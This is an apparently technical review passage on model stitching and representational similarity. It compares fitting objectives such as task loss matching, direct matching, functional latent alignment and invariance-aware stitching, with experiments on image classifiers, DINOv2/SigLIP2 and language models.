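Nobody has fully described the solutions of nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. Each neuron applied the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

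That procedure preserves only the predicted digits, and the probabilities behind them may change. A second experiment used four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training data:

| Change to the network | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor | No extra harm | Extra harm |
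| Add neurons with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | No extra harm | Extra harm |
| Duplicate each neuron and halve the outgoing weights | No extra harm | Some extra harm |
| Add input weights along directions that never vary in the training images | Extra harm | No extra harm |

With almost no noise, all the networks had the same test error. This agrees with the linear theory, in which good performance on new data doesn't require a particular hidden geometry. Weight noise harms a network with added neurons because it makes their outgoing weights, which should be zero, nonzero, so their random activations reach the output. It harms a network with duplicated neurons less because the errors in the two copies partly average out.

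These experiments show that a ReLU network can have a strange hidden layer and still classify well. Braun and colleagues built these layers deliberately, so the experiments don't measure how often training produces them.

### Whether training picks out one geometry

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that training can favour matching representations even when most solutions don't match. They study deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width and depth, and can see differently transformed versions of the same data. The invertible-matrix argument applies here too, so almost all solutions have mismatched hidden layers.

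Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared length of each example's gradient. A layer's gradient is the product of the activations entering it and the error signal coming back. If we scale up a hidden layer's activations and scale down the next weights to match, the next layer's gradient grows and the previous layer's shrinks. As with weight noise, the balance that minimizes the penalty determines the geometry of the representations. Ziyin and Chuang prove that in the solutions with the smallest penalty, every layer of either network matches every other layer up to rotation and scaling.

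This result is too strong to hold for ordinary networks. If every layer matched every other, CKA would be 1 for every pair and each layer would tie with all the rest in the self-check, but linear CKA distinguished the layers well in Balogh and Jelasity's residual networks. The proof also assumes that the network's remaining errors are unrelated to the input, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the match fails without this assumption. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a different balance. The theorem therefore supports the narrower claim that the training method can create a match the task does not require.

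The outputs can also constrain the last hidden layer directly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that score each class by taking the dot product of the last layer's activations with a vector for that class. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last layers differ only by an invertible linear map. This requires the activations and the class vectors to vary in every direction of the last layer. A ten-class classifier can meet that condition only if its last layer has at most nine neurons, but a language model can meet it easily because it has tens of thousands of possible outputs.

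Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. Suppose two networks place four classes at the corners of a square centred on zero. Going round the square, the order is cat, dog, ship, truck in the first network and cat, ship, dog, truck in the second. If each class vector is very long and points at its own corner, both networks give the right class a probability close to 1, so their outputs are almost identical. But no affine map turns one arrangement into the other, because affine maps preserve midpoints. In the first network, the midpoint between cat and ship is the same as the midpoint between dog and truck, while in the second these midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre.

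Stitching these two last layers together fails for the same reason. An affine map can place any three of the four classes correctly, but never all four, so relative accuracy is at most 75% if the classes are equally common. Two networks can therefore have almost identical outputs while their last layers are neither structurally similar nor, with an affine stitching layer, functionally similar. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences between the representations of some CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed similarly well, and attribute these differences to a similar mechanism. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

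### Information that a predictor can use

Almudévar and Ortega start from what a representation makes it possible to predict. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, counts everything one could work out from the representation with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message then has as much information as the original, although it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They measure information relative to a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors that an observer can use:

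*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can achieve when predicting *Y* from *Z*. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest that any of them can achieve without seeing *Z*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the usable information that *Z* carries about *Y*.

For example, let *x* be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the label be 1 when *x* is −2 or 2, and 0 otherwise. Under log loss, the best linear classifier on *x* gives each label probability 1/2 for every input, so *x* has 0 bits of linearly usable information about the label. A linear classifier on |*x*| can separate the labels completely, so |*x*| has 1 bit. Taking the absolute value therefore increases usable information, though it can't increase Shannon information. The layers of an image classifier transform an image in roughly the same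 way.

### Stitching loss as an information gap

To apply this to stitching, let *Z*₁ be the source's activations and *Z*₂ the target representation. Almudévar and Ortega let the predictive family consist of the receiver on its own and the receiver preceded by any allowed stitching layer. They prove that the usable information *Z*₂ adds about the labels, beyond what *Z*₁ already provides, is

gap = max(0, *L*ₛₜᵢₜ꜀ₕ − *L*ₒᵥᵥₙ)

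where the first loss is the lowest that any allowed stitching layer achieves, and the second is that of the receiver's own network. If the receiver's own loss is 0.30 and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.45, the gap is 0.15. If the stitched network has a loss of 0.25, the gap is 0. The gap can't be negative because an observer who has both layers can always ignore the less useful one.

Task loss matching lowers the stitched loss, so it estimates this gap, though an imperfect fit makes the estimate too high.

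A gap of zero means the source provides everything usable that the target does, but the source may also provide more. Almudévar and Ortega therefore call two layers functionally similar only if the gap is zero in both directions. In practice, they score similarity as the lower of the two relative accuracies.

They use a layer's input and output to show why both directions are needed. The layer computes its output from its input, but it may discard information that no map from the output can recover. For a classification task, this creates an asymmetry only if the lost information concerns the class. In the stitching experiments on image classifiers, the asymmetry usually ran the other way, with late layers working well in early positions but not the reverse. An early layer has at least as much Shannon information about the class as a late one, but an affine map and the few layers left in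 the receiver can't use all of it.

Two layers can stitch perfectly in both directions and still contain different information about the task. Suppose the label is a coin toss, and each layer independently reports it correctly 90% of the time. Passing on either report unchanged gives the receiver its usual loss, so the gap in loss is zero in both directions. But the layers make different mistakes, and someone who saw both reports would have about 0.21 bits more information about the label than someone who saw only one. The proof that such layers must contain the same information assumes that equal loss implies this, which the example contradicts. Zero gaps show only that each layer is as useful to the other's receiver as the layer it replaces.

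### From the class to the whole input

Two layers that are similar for a detailed task should also be similar for a coarser version of it. If a stitched network distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks in the same way as the receiver's own network, we can merge its cat and dog outputs into "animal" without changing the stitching layer.

This argument is sound when the two layers support identical predictions for each input. Equal average loss is not enough, although Almudévar and Ortega's version for restricted predictors relies on it. For example, if cats, dogs and trucks are equally common, one layer might confuse only cats with dogs, while another confuses only dogs with trucks. Both layers leave 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the class, and a stitching layer just before the final classifier can make each work with the other's receiver. But if we merge cats and dogs into one class, the first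 layer supports perfect classification and the second does not.

The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input. Almudévar and Ortega define structural similarity, which they call representational similarity, as functional similarity for this task. Two structurally similar layers must therefore contain the same information about the input. Since the answer to any deterministic task depends only on the input, these layers are also functionally similar for every such task.

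When predictors are restricted and an allowed stitching layer turns *Z*₁ into *Z*₂ exactly, the receiving network gets its usual activations and gives its usual outputs. Structural similarity is therefore sufficient for functional similarity. It isn't necessary, because two classifiers can preserve the class equally well while one also retains the background of the image and the other retains the lighting.

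Almudévar and Ortega measure structural similarity by mapping each layer to the other and calculating how much of the target layer's variance the map explains. They again take the lower of the two values. The result depends on which maps they allow. Between layers *A* and *B*, affine maps explain all the variance, while rotations and reflections with a change of scale explain 80%.

Exact matches are rare, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives a bound for squared error. Let *m* be the mean squared gap that the best linear map leaves between the source and the target, which the paper relates to kernel alignment. Let *R* be the receiver's own error, and suppose that moving the activations by some distance moves the receiver's output by at most *κ* times that distance. The best stitched network then has an error of at most

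*R* + *κ*²*m* + 2*κ*√(*mR*)

With *R* = 0.04 and *m* = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 for *κ* = 2 but 1.44 for *κ* = 10. A close structural match therefore guarantees little if the receiver is very sensitive to small changes.

### 12,459 comparisons

Almudévar and Ortega checked these relationships on 58 trained image classifiers, none of them transformers, covering 14 architectures and six data sets from MNIST to ImageNet. They compared 314 pairs of models, with 12,459 layer comparisons in total. They stitched convolutional networks only to convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only to fully connected ones.

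The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often close to zero, but it was large for many pairs. Relative accuracy in one direction therefore often predicts relative accuracy in the other poorly.

As the structural score approached 1, the probability that relative accuracy exceeded 95% also approached 1. Many pairs with low structural scores also had high relative accuracy, as expected if structural similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. However, Almudévar and Ortega used task loss matching, which can inflate the scores of distant layers, so the experiment may overstate how often layers with different structures are functionally similar.

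Almudévar and Ortega compared detailed and coarse tasks using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They kept the same networks and trained new final classifiers for the groups. Relative accuracy was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the individual classes, and they attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training. Some of the groups' advantage is automatic, since confusing two classes from the same group no longer counts as a mistake.

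In the fully connected networks, CKA correlated closely with the structural score based on rotation and scaling, with an *R*² of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega take this as evidence that CKA approximates a measure of usable information. But that information is about the other layer's activations, so the correlation doesn't mean that CKA predicts task performance.

### Matching layers with different functions

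Braun and colleagues find that networks can have matching representations but different functions, which seems to conflict with Almudévar and Ortega's argument that structural similarity guarantees functional similarity.

Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean what the whole network computes, including the readout weights *W*₂. Two networks with identical hidden layers therefore have different functions if one reads out whether an image shows an animal and the other reads out whether it was taken outdoors. Almudévar and Ortega instead hold the task fixed and compare what a suitable readout could extract from each layer. By this definition, the two hidden layers are functionally similar for either task, because each could replace the other without any change to the receiver.

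The papers agree that networks can perform the same task with different representations. In fact, stitching can't detect any of the variety that Braun and colleagues describe. Take two solutions of the same linear task, with hidden activations *H* and *H*′ and readout weights *W*₂ and *W*₂′. On the training inputs, both produce the same outputs, so *HW*₂ = *H*′*W*₂′. Let the stitching layer be *M* = *W*₂(*W*₂′)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The stitched network's output is

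*HMW*₂′ = *HW*₂(*W*₂′)⁺*W*₂′ = *H*′*W*₂′(*W*₂′)⁺*W*₂′ = *H*′*W*₂′

which is exactly the receiver's usual output. The same construction works in the other direction. The hidden layer shaped like an elephant is therefore functionally identical, by this test, to the one that reflects the hierarchy.

### A layer can tie with itself but not lose

When we compare a layer with itself, the gap is zero because the identity map is an allowed stitching layer and leaves the receiver's loss unchanged. Zero is the lowest possible gap, so another layer can match it but not have a smaller one.

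Relative accuracy lacks this limit, although Almudévar and Ortega present it as a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the receiver's own accuracy is 90%, and after training on the task the stitched network reaches 91% with the layer itself and 92% with a deeper layer. Relative accuracy then ranks the deeper layer above the layer itself. This is how task loss matching could fail the self-check so often. If both stitched networks also have a lower loss than the receiver's own network, both gaps are zero.

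The guarantee applies to the best possible stitching layer. After training, stitching a layer to itself might give a slightly higher loss on test images than the receiver's own network, while stitching in a different layer gives a lower one. A researcher can prevent this reversal by including the untrained identity map among the candidate stitching layers.

Clipping at zero removes the paradox, but it doesn't help distinguish layers. In the earlier toy network, all four combinations of source and position do better than the original network, so with error rate as the loss, clipping sets all four gaps to zero.

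Testing both directions and taking the lower score helps more. In the toy network, relative accuracy is 250% when layer 2 replaces layer 1 and 150% in the other direction. The lower score is below the 200% for each layer compared with itself. In Balogh and Jelasity's residual networks, the last block could replace the first with no visible loss, but relative accuracy fell to 0.40 in the other direction, so the lower score would clearly distinguish the two blocks.

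Taking the lower of two relative accuracies doesn't guarantee that a layer will pass the self-check, because both can exceed the layer's score against itself. When Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2 together, each receiving model usually did better with the other model's layer than with its own. Clipping the gap in each direction at zero and taking the larger one would guarantee a pass and still separate layers that fail in one direction.

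Neither change would distinguish the two networks that Smith and colleagues trained, one to recognise digits by colour and the other by shape. With the cut before the first block, the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver in both directions, so both gaps are probably close to zero. On images where colour and shape both reveal the digit, the two networks are functionally similar under the definition, and they differ only in what else they represent.

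## Other ways to fit and test the stitching layer

Task loss matching can give high scores to distant layers and to networks that use different information. Researchers have tried to repair stitching by changing what the stitching layer has to match, or by changing the inputs they fit it on. The fitting objectives differ mainly in where they compare the stitched network with the receiver's own network:

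| Objective | What the fit matches | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Activations at the join | No |
| Functional latent alignment | Activations at the join and at the later layers, up to the last before the classifier | No |
| Final feature matching | Activations at the last layer before the classifier | No |
| Task loss matching on outputs | The receiver's class probabilities | No |
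| Task loss matching on labels | The correct answers | Yes |

### The dispute over direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise because it fits the stitching layer structurally but scores it functionally, by the stitched network's accuracy. In their experiments, it also passed the self-check, tracked probe accuracy fairly steadily, and produced normal-looking activations whenever accuracy was high.

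The main objection to direct matching is that it penalises every difference from the target equally, including differences that don't affect the receiver's output. *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) illustrates this with three maps whose outputs are equally far from the target. Direct matching rates all three the same, although only two preserve the receiver's output.

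How much this matters depends on the kind of map. With source activations *X* and target *Y*, an unrestricted linear fit produces *XX*⁺*Y*. If the receiver then multiplies by weights *W*, the result is *XX*⁺*YW*, which is also the best linear fit from *X* to *YW*. Errors in directions the receiver doesn't use therefore don't worsen the fit in the directions it does use. If the map is placed just before a linear classifier, direct matching already gives the best squared-error fit to the receiver's usual class scores.

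The objection is stronger when the receiver applies a nonlinear function. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the receiver's output depended only on whether an activation was above 1, but direct matching fitted the activation's exact value. The objection also applies when the map can pass on only a few directions, because directions that don't affect the receiver's output can then take the place of those that do.

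It applies most clearly to the structural version of direct matching, which scores the remaining distance. Suppose the target has one neuron that the receiver uses and another that it doesn't use, and the unused neuron has a hundred times the variance. A source that reproduces only the first neuron gives 100% relative accuracy but leaves about 99% of the target's variance unexplained.

Some of direct matching's poor scores may also come from how researchers have fitted it. Balogh and Jelasity fitted it on 100 images. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that using so few images put direct matching at a disadvantage, as did leaving the networks' normalisation statistics unadjusted. For a fairer comparison, they fitted it on the whole training set.

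### Matching the later layers as well

Functional latent alignment keeps the direct matching term and adds a similar term for the layers after the join. Let *t*ₗ(*x*) be the activations at layer *l* of the receiver's own network, and *u*ₗ(*x*) the activations at the same layer of the stitched network. The stitching layer minimises the average over inputs of

Σₗ *c*ₗ ‖*u*ₗ(*x*) − *t*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*t*ₗ(*x*)‖

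where *l* runs from the join to the last layer before the classifier. The weights *c*ₗ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the target stops layers with large activations from dominating. Putting all the weight on the first term gives direct matching, up to scale, and putting it all on the last gives a form of final feature matching.

Suppose one map leaves gaps of 30%, 10% and 5% at the join and the next two layers, and another leaves gaps of 20%, 30% and 40%. The second map scores better under direct matching because its gap at the join is smaller. The first scores better under functional latent alignment because its average gap is 15% instead of 30%.

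The objective stops before the class scores so that the map can't exploit irregularities in how the receiver separates the classes. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested whether this helps by stitching networks that differ in robustness to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Their ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but no adversarial ones. A robust version, trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, classified 85.5% of the clean images and 40.7% of the adversarial ones correctly.

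They then fitted stitching layers on adversarial examples. When they joined two ordinary networks by task loss matching, the hybrid lost accuracy on clean images but gained some robustness that neither network had, so the stitching layer had added robustness instead of detecting it. With direct matching and functional latent alignment, the hybrid's accuracy and robustness changed smoothly from one network's values to the other's as they moved the join.

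Functional latent alignment usually produced more accurate hybrids than direct matching, but direct matching often did better at the deeper joins when the source was ordinary and the receiver was robust. Both methods fell to chance accuracy at the last layer before the classifier.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched layers at different depths. Functional latent alignment again gave high scores when deep layers replaced shallow ones and lower scores when shallow layers replaced deep ones, although the fit used no labels or class scores. The pattern emerged gradually as they added terms for later layers. They concluded that the pattern reflects how the networks work and isn't an artefact of training on the task.

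This weakens the case for blaming the task loss alone, but it doesn't rule out abnormal activations. With equal weights and five matched layers after the join, the activations at the join get only a sixth of the weight, so the map can leave a large gap there if that makes later gaps smaller. When Athanasiadis and colleagues averaged the scores from the two directions, they could correctly match each layer to itself.

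### Inputs the source cannot tell apart

None of these objectives reliably detects when two networks use different information. Athanasiadis and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper (ICML 2026), attribute this to the inputs used to fit the stitching layer. Features tend to occur together in ordinary images, so the stitching layer can learn to translate one into another.

In their experiment with added coloured pixels, high agreement often appeared at a deeper layer with direct matching than with the other objectives, but it still appeared at the deeper joins of the convolutional networks and at the last layer of the vision transformers.

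Invariance-aware stitching replaces each training image *x* with a synthetic image *x*′ that the source represents in almost the same way:

‖*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)‖ / ‖*s*(*x*)‖ ≤ *ρ*

*s* is the source and *ρ* is a small tolerance. Athanasiadis and colleagues make *x*′ by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels over 200 steps until the source's activations match. They then fit the stitching layer on these synthetic images, using the receiver's response to *x*′ as the target, and test the layer on ordinary images.

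A small example shows why this is stricter. Suppose every image has a colour and a shape, each coded as 1 or −1, and the two always match in the training data. The source outputs only the colour, and the receiver normally takes only the shape as input. On the original images, the map that leaves the colour unchanged reproduces the target exactly. The synthetic images keep the colour, because changing it would change the source's output, but their shapes can be anything. If the shapes are unrelated to the colours, the best least-squares map outputs 0 for every image, and the receiver does no better than chance.

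The method needs a target from the receiver. If *x*′ keeps the label of *x*, the source's activations and the desired answers are almost the same as before, so the stricter inputs make no difference. As expected, stitching on labels still exploited the added pixels in the experiments, even with synthetic images. Fitting to the receiver's outputs reduced the problem, and direct matching and functional latent alignment largely removed it in most architectures. In the small vision transformer, direct matching was clearly more effective than functional latent alignment.

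Invariance-aware stitching also showed a difference between robust and ordinary networks that standard stitching had missed. Robust networks were less similar to ordinary ones than standard stitching suggests, and pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other combination.

The agreement score in these experiments compares the stitched network's class probabilities, *h*, with those of the receiver's own network, *g*:

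agreement = *g*·*h* / max(*g*·*g*, *h*·*h*)

If *g* is (0.9, 0.1) and *h* is (0.6, 0.4), the agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71. It reaches 1 only when *g* and *h* are identical.

The synthetic images begin as noise, and the receiver never trained on anything like them. Low agreement could mean that the networks rely on different features, or only that the receiver responds oddly to strange images, so the method may understate similarity. The method also can't be stricter than ordinary stitching if the source preserves nearly everything about the image, because *x*′ must then be almost the same as *x*.

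### Small errors that grow

Mai and colleagues found a different problem when they stitched the large vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Direct matching brought the mapped activations very close to the target, but the network's final activations were still much farther from the receiver's usual ones, especially when the models were joined at an early layer.

The frozen layers after the join can enlarge a small error. If each layer increased the error by 20%, an error from a join after layer 2 of 24 would be about 55 times as large by the end, compared with 1.44 times for a join after layer 22.

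Mai and colleagues therefore fit the stitching layer to the final features, the activations just before the classifier:

minimise over *T* the average of ‖*r*(*T*(*s*(*x*))) − *r*(*t*(*x*))‖²

where *r* is the receiver without its classifier. This reduced the gap at the end without noticeably increasing the gap at the join. The fit needs no labels, and it doesn't seem to need images from the task either. A stitching layer fitted on 1.1 million general images did about as well on satellite photographs and on animal species as one fitted on images from those tasks.

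Their full method pre-trains the stitching layer with final feature matching, then trains it with task loss matching. The table gives accuracy on the satellite images for three ways of starting the task training.

| Start | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 38.7% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
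| Direct matching | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 35.8% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Final feature matching | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The starting point matters most at layer 2, where the training signal has to pass back through 22 frozen layers. Starting from final features more than doubles the accuracy of stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 there. By layer 22, the difference is only two or three points.

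These accuracies can't be compared directly with those of the unmodified models, because the stitching layer also adapts the network to satellite images. Linear probes on DINOv2 and SigLIP2 reach only 46.7% and 53.5%. At layer 22, stitching DINOv2 to itself as a control raises its accuracy to 69.9%, and using SigLIP2's activations raises it to 72.2%. The added layer therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the apparent gain over DINOv2.

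The control works poorly at layer 6. DINOv2 stitched to itself reaches 41.5% and SigLIP2 50.5%, both below their linear probes. A stitching layer that left the activations unchanged would have matched the probes, so the fit either failed to find such a map or overfitted the 14,260 training images. Some of the advantage of stitching different models at this depth may therefore come from a poorly fitted control. Comparing with the probes as well guards against this.

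Mai and colleagues also checked which model the hybrid behaves more like. They used satellite images that only one of the two self-stitched models classified correctly. When SigLIP2 was the source and DINOv2 the receiver, the hybrid matched SigLIP2 in being right or wrong on 202 of these 313 images. On animal species, the hybrids instead tended to follow DINOv2, the stronger model there, whether it was the source or the receiver.

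### What a failed stitch shows

When Balogh and Jelasity treat a low score from task loss matching as evidence against functional similarity, they assume that training finds a working map if one exists. The results for DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 2 are a clear counterexample. Task loss matching reached 25.1%, but the same kind of stitching layer, trained on the same task from a better start, reached 51.7%, so the first fit missed a good map. Someone who saw only the lower score would wrongly conclude that SigLIP2 can't use DINOv2's early activations.

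Starting task training from the direct matching map, as Balogh and Jelasity did, isn't a reliable safeguard, because training can make the map worse. At this join, the direct matching map gave 49.4% accuracy, and training it on the task lowered that to 33.1%.

The type of stitching layer complicates this example. Mai and colleagues mostly used a small two-layer nonlinear network, which is more powerful than the usual affine map. When they tried a linear stitching layer, apparently with the same two-stage training, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 reached only 26.1%, while the opposite direction reached 50.3%. Perhaps no linear map works well from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at that depth, or perhaps the training again failed to find one. Either way, a failure is evidence only against the class of maps they tried.

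Fitting a stitching layer can fail even when a perfect map exists. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a large vision transformer to itself using synthetic images that the source could barely distinguish from the originals. The ideal layer would have left the activations unchanged, but fitting to the receiver's outputs didn't find that solution, and they treated the check as failed for that model. A failed stitch therefore doesn't prove that two networks are dissimilar, since it can happen when a network is stitched to itself.

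Linear direct matching doesn't have this problem, because least squares finds the affine map that best fits the data. If a large gap remains, no affine map comes close to the target on those inputs. But the receiver might still work well with activations far from the target, so a large gap is evidence of a structural difference and weaker evidence of a functional one.

A failed task-loss stitch is stronger evidence that two representations are incompatible if the same procedure can stitch the receiver to itself at the same depth, and if stitches trained from several initializations and with several objectives all fail. Researchers rarely report these checks. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, notes that few have investigated which parts of networks cannot be stitched together.

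### Stitching language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching to join smaller and larger language models from the same family. They fitted affine maps in both directions at once, penalizing any change to activations mapped to the other model and back. They joined a fixed layer of the smaller model to the layer of the larger model with the highest average SVCCA correlation to it.

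The table shows the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. In the last two columns, the activations go to the other model's space and back without passing through any of that model's layers.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Smaller, there and back | Larger, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
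| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals, limited mainly by the smaller model. That description fits the hybrid that stitches GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, whose loss almost equals the smaller model's. The other five hybrids are clearly worse than both of their source models. For Gemma-2, stitching the smaller model into the larger one adds 0.92 to the larger model's loss, so the hybrid gives the correct next token, by geometric mean, about 40% as much probability as the larger model does.

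Almost nothing is lost when the smaller model's activations are mapped to the larger model's space and back, so the map up must preserve nearly all the information the smaller model needs. But the larger model's later layers can't use that information as well as they use their normal activations. The larger model may need information that the smaller one lacks, or the errors at the join may grow as they did in the vision models. Chen and colleagues didn't train on the next-token loss, which they thought would take more compute than necessary, so we can't tell how much better a map trained that way would have worked.

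They also tested individual directions in the activations. A probe trained to detect a concept in the smaller Pythia model worked on the larger model's mapped activations without retraining, about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. In Gemma-2, they transferred directions that make a model reply in a particular language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Since the maps were fitted without labels for these concepts, successful transfer is better evidence of shared features than a classifier's accuracy after task loss matching.

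### Swapping part of an activation

Stitching replaces the whole activation at the join, so the map only needs to produce one workable activation for each answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes a stricter test that replaces only the part of the activation that matters for behaviour.

The method learns a rotation for each network, so that the first *d* coordinates of the rotated activations hold the information that affects behaviour. It then takes the receiving network's activation *h*₁ on one input and another network's activation *h*₂ on a different input, and combines them:

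new activation = *Q*₁⁻¹((*I* − *D*)*Q*₁*h*₁ + *DQ*₂*h*₂)

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the rotations, which may also rescale the activations, and *D* keeps the first *d* coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the receiving network has counted three objects and the other network has counted five, the receiving network should now behave as if it had counted five.

Training includes swaps in both directions between networks and swaps between different inputs to the same network. Swaps within a network encourage a rotation that keeps irrelevant information out of the shared coordinates. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected behaviour in the worst-performing direction.

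Grant tested the method on small recurrent networks trained to see a number of objects and then produce the same number of responses. Swaps between networks worked with as few as four shared coordinates. Ordinary stitching was almost perfect even when the map could pass on only two dimensions. Grant takes this to mean that stitching is less restrictive, because it can use activity in the source network that has no effect on that network's own behaviour. The comparison is slightly uneven because the stitching scores cover only the direction in which the map was trained.

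The method also disagreed with structural indices. CKA was fairly high between the hidden states of recurrent networks and transformers doing the counting task, but swaps between them mostly failed. A recurrent network carries its count forward in its hidden state, whereas these transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at each step, so replacing the hidden state at one step doesn't give the transformer a new count. CKA can't detect this difference because it compares activations without testing how they affect the network's behavior.

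Swaps can also target a particular quantity. Grant could manipulate a number represented in recurrent networks, whether they were trained to copy the count, round it or give its remainder after division by four. But the numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks, which suggests that those networks encode them differently.

In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or non-toxic, with three training runs of each. For toxic models, exchanging activations worked better with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference.

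Swapping can also produce abnormal activations. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes, at least one swap of this kind produces activations outside the normal range.

Their partial remedy is a penalty that pulls each new activation towards the average of normal activations that should carry the same information. In an experiment on a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without reducing accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of using hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Adding a similar penalty to task loss matching would combine that method with direct matching.

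### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, and each needs its own check.

| Question | Suitable method | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source contain information the receiver can use for the task? | Task loss matching after final feature matching | Stitch the receiver to itself, and try an untrained source |
| Can the source supply activations like the receiver's usual ones? | Direct matching, scored by both distance and accuracy | Fit the map on enough images |
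| Do the receiver's later layers process the mapped activations as usual? | Functional latent alignment | Score both directions |
| Do two networks rely on the same features? | Invariance-aware stitching | Stitch a network to itself using synthetic images |
| Do two networks encode a particular quantity in the same way? | Model Alignment Search | Check that swaps leave the activations normal |

Someone who only wants to build a working hybrid can use direct matching to rule out bad joins with little compute. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) tested this on hybrids of an image generator and CLIP. Joins past CLIP's early blocks had about ten times the direct matching loss of earlier joins. Even after further training of the whole hybrid, they scored below 5 on an image retrieval test, compared with around 49 for the earlier joins. Among the good joins, the loss was a poor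 guide to which was best. The join with the lowest loss scored 48.3, and the best scored 49.7.

Researchers who want to know where fine-tuning changed a model may not need a stitching layer. Two versions of the same model usually have compatible activations, so the lower layers of one can feed directly into the upper layers of the other. This avoids questions about how powerful a stitching layer is or how well it was trained.

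*Represented but misread* (2026) applied this approach to the language model OLMo 2, using a test of how well its judgements discriminate. The original model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned one −0.50. A hybrid with the original's first 16 layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers scored −0.01, while one with the fine-tuned model's first six layers and the original's upper layers scored −0.48. The harmful change was therefore in the early layers. In a second model, Apertus, one hybrid did worse than the fine-tuned version and another did better than both versions, so a hybrid's score can fall outside the range set by the two models it combines, even without a fitted map.
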